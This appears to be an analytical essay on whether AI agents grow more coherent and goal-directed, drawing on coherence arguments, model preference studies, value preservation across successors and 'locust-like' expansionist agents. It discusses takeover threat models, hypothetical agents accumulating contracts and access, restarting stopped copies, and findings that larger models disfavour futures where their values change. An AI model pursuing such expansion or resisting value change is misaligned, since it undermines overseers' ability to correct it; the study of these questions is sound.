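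An incoherent stage could also make a later, coherent stage more dangerous. An agent that is only a bundle of habits may still win thousands of contracts, and its clients may close the departments that could have replaced it. If a later version acquires a single long-run goal, it will start with those contracts, budgets and access.

### Three routes to coherence

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways AI could become more coherent. An agent may reform its own conflicting preferences, the people or training processes that produce agents may favour coherent ones, or coherent agents may beat incoherent ones in competition.

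Her example of the first route is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something less useful than the original $5 membership. The assistant may want its owner to have a good membership and to save money, but weigh these aims differently from one choice to the next. If it could notice this, it would have a reason to settle on one set of weights.

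Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function doesn't remove that reason. Grace argues that coherence also depends on an agent's internal preferences. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a conflict to resolve and will probably drive off eventually.

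Grace expects reform to make an agent less conflicted but otherwise leave it much the same. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones might settle on twelve, but it is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. Similarly, the habit bundle might limit its discounts and stop giving away $1,500 to keep a customer who brings in $800. It would waste less and pursue sales more effectively, but it wouldn't acquire a thirty-year plan to control computing power.

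Nobody knows how strong these pressures are. Grace notes that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. In the Allais paradox, for example, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so the two preferences together violate independence.

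Human history may be a poor guide to AI, since software can change much faster than people. How hard it is for an agent to become coherent depends on what mechanisms it has for noticing and fixing its internal conflicts. The habit bundle has none, so it could become coherent only through its vendor's choices or through competition.

### Does a market reward one goal?

In a 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein argued that coherence tends to fall as intelligence rises, so very capable AI is more likely to be a "hot mess" than a single-minded optimizer. In his survey, people rated machine learning models, living things and organisations for intelligence and coherence, and in all three groups, those rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent.

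These are only impressions, and the people who gave them may have confused coherence with simplicity. An oak tree is easy to describe, but a dry one in a box with a lever that dispensed water wouldn't pull the lever. More intelligent things also act in more varied situations, which can make a consistent aim harder to see.

The choice of organisations alone could have produced the pattern. Imagine 100 organisations, with 25 for each combination of high or low intelligence and high or low coherence, so that the two traits are unrelated. Suppose people have heard only of the organisations that are high in at least one trait. Among those, half of the intelligent organisations are coherent, compared with all of the unintelligent ones.

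Daniel Kokotajlo, who also commented on Christiano's stories, replied that developers and markets select for intelligence multiplied by coherence, so an agent too incoherent to take over the world will also struggle to compete for customers. By this measure, an agent with intelligence 10 and coherence 0.3 scores 3 and loses to one with intelligence 6 and coherence 0.8, which scores 4.8. Kokotajlo still expects early AI systems to be about as messy as people.

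Markets reward consistency within a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9% the chance is about 90%. In the 2026 Hot Mess measurements, longer reasoning came with more erratic errors, so vendors have plenty of room to improve.

But an agent that is a bundle of habits could complete every job reliably and still pursue conflicting ends in different jobs. A client who hires an agent for customer support has no reason to pay extra for one that pursues the same goal when it negotiates with suppliers. The client might even avoid such an agent, because an agent with its own overall goal could sacrifice one client's interests to serve that goal elsewhere.

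Conflicts between jobs cost money when the jobs affect each other. For example, an agent may habitually promise customers delivery within a week and also habitually pick the cheapest supplier, who needs three weeks. The vendor can fix this by making the agent check delivery times before it promises a date. The agent then serves its client more consistently, but it still has no goal beyond the client's work.

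Kokotajlo's argument becomes more convincing as jobs become longer and broader. An agent that ran a whole company for ten years would constantly have to weigh sales against safety and this year's profits against later growth. To be consistent in that one job, it would need something close to a single set of priorities.

Even so, large organisations do this kind of work while remaining divided. Departments fight over budgets, and new leaders abandon their predecessors' plans. Contracts, budgets and rules keep these conflicts manageable without giving everyone the same goal. An AI with many drives might become powerful in the same way. Its lack of unity wouldn't make it harmless either, since people disagree about a great deal and still have far more control over the world than any other animal.

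### Exploiting incoherent rivals

*Agency and Coherence* explains how competition could favour coherence even among agents that can't reflect on their preferences. Its example is a population of replicators with randomly chosen reflexes. Some turn situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A, and so achieve nothing. Others never undo their work. If reaching C helps a replicator copy itself, the second kind will spread.

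The pressure to become coherent grows once coherent agents exist. A coherent rival can look for a bad combination of reflexes that a passive environment would expose only by accident. For example, clients might discover that the habit bundle offers a discount whenever they mention leaving, and then mention it every month. According to the essay, developers usually train models without such opponents, so the pressure is weaker during training.

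Coherence can also slow an agent down. A comment on the essay compares a coherent agent that takes one unit of time per step with an agent that takes 0.99 units but makes an incoherent move in 1% of its steps. If one such move loses the race, the faster agent wins a race of n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability is about 50.5% for 68 steps and just under 50% for 69, so the faster agent is more likely to win any race of up to 68 steps. The calculation no longer holds if the coherent agent can exploit its rival's mistakes.

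Exploitation may not remove every incoherent agent either. Suppose it costs $200 to probe a rival for a weakness and a successful probe brings in $1,000. Probing is then profitable only while more than 20% of rivals have a weakness. If coherent agents cost more to build, vendors could keep selling incoherent ones as long as these made up less than 20% of rivals.

Rivals also exploit only the conflicts they can find and profit from. Once the habit bundle's vendor limits its discounts, clients can no longer exploit them. The agent may still restart stopped copies in one context and delete them in another, because nobody has found a way to profit from the difference.

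### Reasons to keep many values

An agent that can reflect on conflicts between its values may still decline to become a global maximizer. Some supporters of shard theory argue that such an agent judges any change to itself by the values it already has. A person who values both friendship and honesty may work out when to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, but might refuse a pill that replaced both values with a single score, since this would change what they cared about.

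Grace doubts that an incoherent creature must always, by its own standards, want to reform. But an agent can become coherent by removing the conflicts between its values, without reducing them to one simple goal. It could give them stable weights, which would make it much more consistent across contexts even if it still cared about many things.

An agent might also keep its own patchwork but build a separate system that maximizes a fixed goal. People are messy, and some of them might do this. Defenders of the patchwork view answer that nobody knows how to design a highly capable maximizer, because capable systems come from training, which doesn't produce that structure. This obstacle may be temporary. A developer could, for example, put a capable model in a loop that proposes plans, scores them against a fixed goal and carries out the best one. That might be inefficient, but it doesn't look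 impossible.

### Are preferences becoming more consistent?

The best-known evidence that language models become more coherent as they improve comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders. They then fitted a model in which every outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

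P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Φ turns the standardized difference into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18, the standardized difference is 0.6/√(0.18 + 0.18) = 1, and the formula predicts that the model will choose the first outcome about 84% of the time. If such a formula predicts most of a model's choices, a single ranking describes them well.

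Larger models fitted the formula better and had fewer circular preferences like those of Gustafsson's academic. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

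Mazeika and colleagues also found that the models' preferences were moderately aligned with non-coercive power and with spreading AI systems similar to themselves. More capable models were more opposed to coercive power. Larger models also gave lower ratings than smaller ones to futures in which their values had changed, but the paper cautions that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

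One result suggests a different kind of incoherence. Larger models increasingly discounted delayed money along a hyperbolic curve, as people often do. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,400 in six months, since the later payment is worth 1,400/1.6 = $875 to it. If both payments are delayed by another 24 months, they are worth about $294 and $350, so it plans to wait for the larger one. Two years later, it will prefer the $1,000. A model's preferences could therefore be transitive today and still be inconsistent over time.

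Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, tested whether such rankings stay consistent when the options change slightly. They took 100 statements from the earlier study, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. For example, a model fails the test if it chooses the fourth version 50% of the time but the fifth only 48%.

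Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these seven-step series passed. The models could nearly always tell which of two versions was better when they saw them side by side, so they weren't simply confused about the order. Size didn't reliably help, but letting a model reason first did in all three GPT-5.4 models from OpenAI:

| Model | Series passed without reasoning | Series passed with reasoning |
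|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because a single small dip fails a whole series. A model with an independent 8% chance of a dip at each of the six steps would pass only about 61% of series. The test can also be too lenient, since a series passes if the model's choices never change. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices varied little between better and worse versions, so some of its apparent coherence may be insensitivity to the difference.

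Models also did best on statements about life and species and much worse on those about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains real disagreement on those last two subjects. This pattern looks more like context-dependence than random variation, which should affect all subjects about equally.

A consistent ranking might also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes consistently. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. If the rankings motivated the models, the models should have worked harder for outcomes they ranked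 highly.

The models didn't do better work for outcomes they ranked highly. Judges who couldn't see the offers preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since judges preferred the work they did when urged to make an effort 76.8% of the time. The prizes did have some effect, because the work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices don't show that a preference affects behaviour elsewhere. One would expect this of the habit bundle, since the way it answers questions about outcomes needn't control the way it writes.

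In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, which reduced the gap between answering and acting. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles. They were also more likely to avoid the long version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, than the long version of a creative one. Nearly all the models preferred questions that invited the kind of text they write when they can write anything. The researchers think that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, so preferences may become more consistent without any customer asking for it.

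This supports the trend in *Utility Engineering*, but only for choices of the same kind. A model could rank questions consistently and rank jobs consistently without having a goal that connects the two rankings. Wang and colleagues also note that a study by Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. The evidence so far gives some reason to expect more consistent rankings as models improve, but much less reason to expect one long-run goal that governs everything they do.

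### When agents can preserve their values

Even if agents become coherent, competition may keep changing what they value. This depends partly on whether an agent can ensure that its successors share its values. If it can, it could compete as ruthlessly as any rival now and later use the resources it gains for whatever it cares about. AI researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption. If it held for every set of values, competition would no longer favour some values over others, and the first agents able to preserve their values could lock them in for the long run.

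But checking successors takes resources, and an agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the checking. Suppose each agent could leave two successors per generation if it used no resources on checking. A lineage that uses a share s of its resources on checking, and keeps its values in a share q of successors, grows by a factor of 2(1 − s)q per generation.

| Resources spent on checking | Successors that keep the values | Growth per generation |
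|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | × 1.70 |
| 3% | 95% | × 1.84 |
| 10% | 99% | × 1.78 |

The lineage in the middle grows fastest, so selection favours a fairly high level of stability but not the highest. Successors that drift start lineages with new values, which gives selection more variation to act on.

New opportunities can favour less caution. If a new design let agents leave three successors instead of two, but nobody could check its values, a reckless lineage that adopted it would grow by a factor of 3 × 0.85 = 2.55. Agents that waited until they could verify the design would fall behind.

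Reliable copying would reduce this pressure, and copying should be easier for AI systems than for parents or governments. But it wouldn't necessarily make the systems coherent, because an agent could preserve conflicting drives as exactly as a single goal. Even if values kept drifting, some agents could stay coherent long enough to be dangerous.

### Locusts and cooperators

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a kind of value system that could break the strategy-stealing assumption. "Locust-like" agents want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, whereas another agent might want to use that galaxy for something.

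Agreements don't help much against locusts. Two ordinary rivals in an arms race would both prefer to spend less on weapons, so they gain from a deal that both can enforce. Locusts value the expansion itself, so by their own standards they lose nothing when they waste resources on it. Agents competing with them may also have handicaps, such as a refusal to lie or a need to protect fragile humans.

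Locust-like agents could arise from merely expansive ones. An agent may first ask for more budget because doing so led to renewals, and later versions may come to value larger budgets in every context. Carlsmith suggests that competition could push agents in this direction by favouring those that value useful means for their own sake. The result would be a coherent agent whose goal is expansion. A simple replicator could also spread like a blight without any goal, although Carlsmith expects agents that must fight intelligent rivals to need intelligence themselves.

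Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more hopeful about competition. He points out that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single kind has replaced the rest. When one kind becomes common, others gain by specializing against it, which reduces its advantage. He also argues that competition produced human kindness, loyalty and fairness, because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. Rules such as "don't steal" save people from calculating the consequences each time.

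Millidge therefore thinks a world of many competing AI systems might develop values that people would recognize. But he notes that AI may lack the conditions that produced those values in people. One system might become stronger than all the others combined. Systems might merge instead of trading. They might also be clever enough to calculate when betrayal would benefit them, and so need no general rule against it. Parts of a merged mind could also copy themselves at the expense of the whole, as cancer cells do.

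Millidge's critics reply that cooperation among AI systems need not include people. Humans cooperate with one another on a huge scale, and this has done little for most other animals. His argument gives a good reason to expect AI systems to form alliances, but a much weaker reason to expect them to feel anything like affection for those who have nothing to offer them.

How much damage locusts could do depends on how many resources it takes to defend against them. If an agent with 100 units of resources can protect them by using 5, it can use the other 95 for whatever it values. If protection takes 60, it has to devote most of its resources to conflict, and may end up behaving much like its attacker. In space, distance might favour defenders, and one respondent to Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 80%. But large, efficient structures might be easy targets, and an attacker might be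 able to set off destruction that no local defence could stop.

When resources are easy to defend, there is also a limit to how much locusts can gain by growing faster. If they grow 1% faster than their rivals each round while unclaimed resources last, they gain about 22% on them in 20 rounds. Once everything has an owner who can defend it, the advantage stops growing, a limit that wouldn't apply if locusts could seize what others own.

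Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require people to prevent or restrain some competition, at least from locust-like agents, but he also worries about how much control this might take. Such control could suppress harmless variety, or the wrong people could gain it. Millidge is more doubtful that relief from competition would produce good values. He expects agents with plenty of spare resources to drift at random, and most random changes to make them worse.

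Because of drift, spare resources may not protect human values, but they do help incoherent agents survive. Suppose the habit bundle wastes 10% of its revenue on conflicting habits. If its vendor has a profit margin of 30% before that waste, it can keep selling the bundle for years. If competition cuts that margin to 5%, the vendor has to fix the habits or leave the market.
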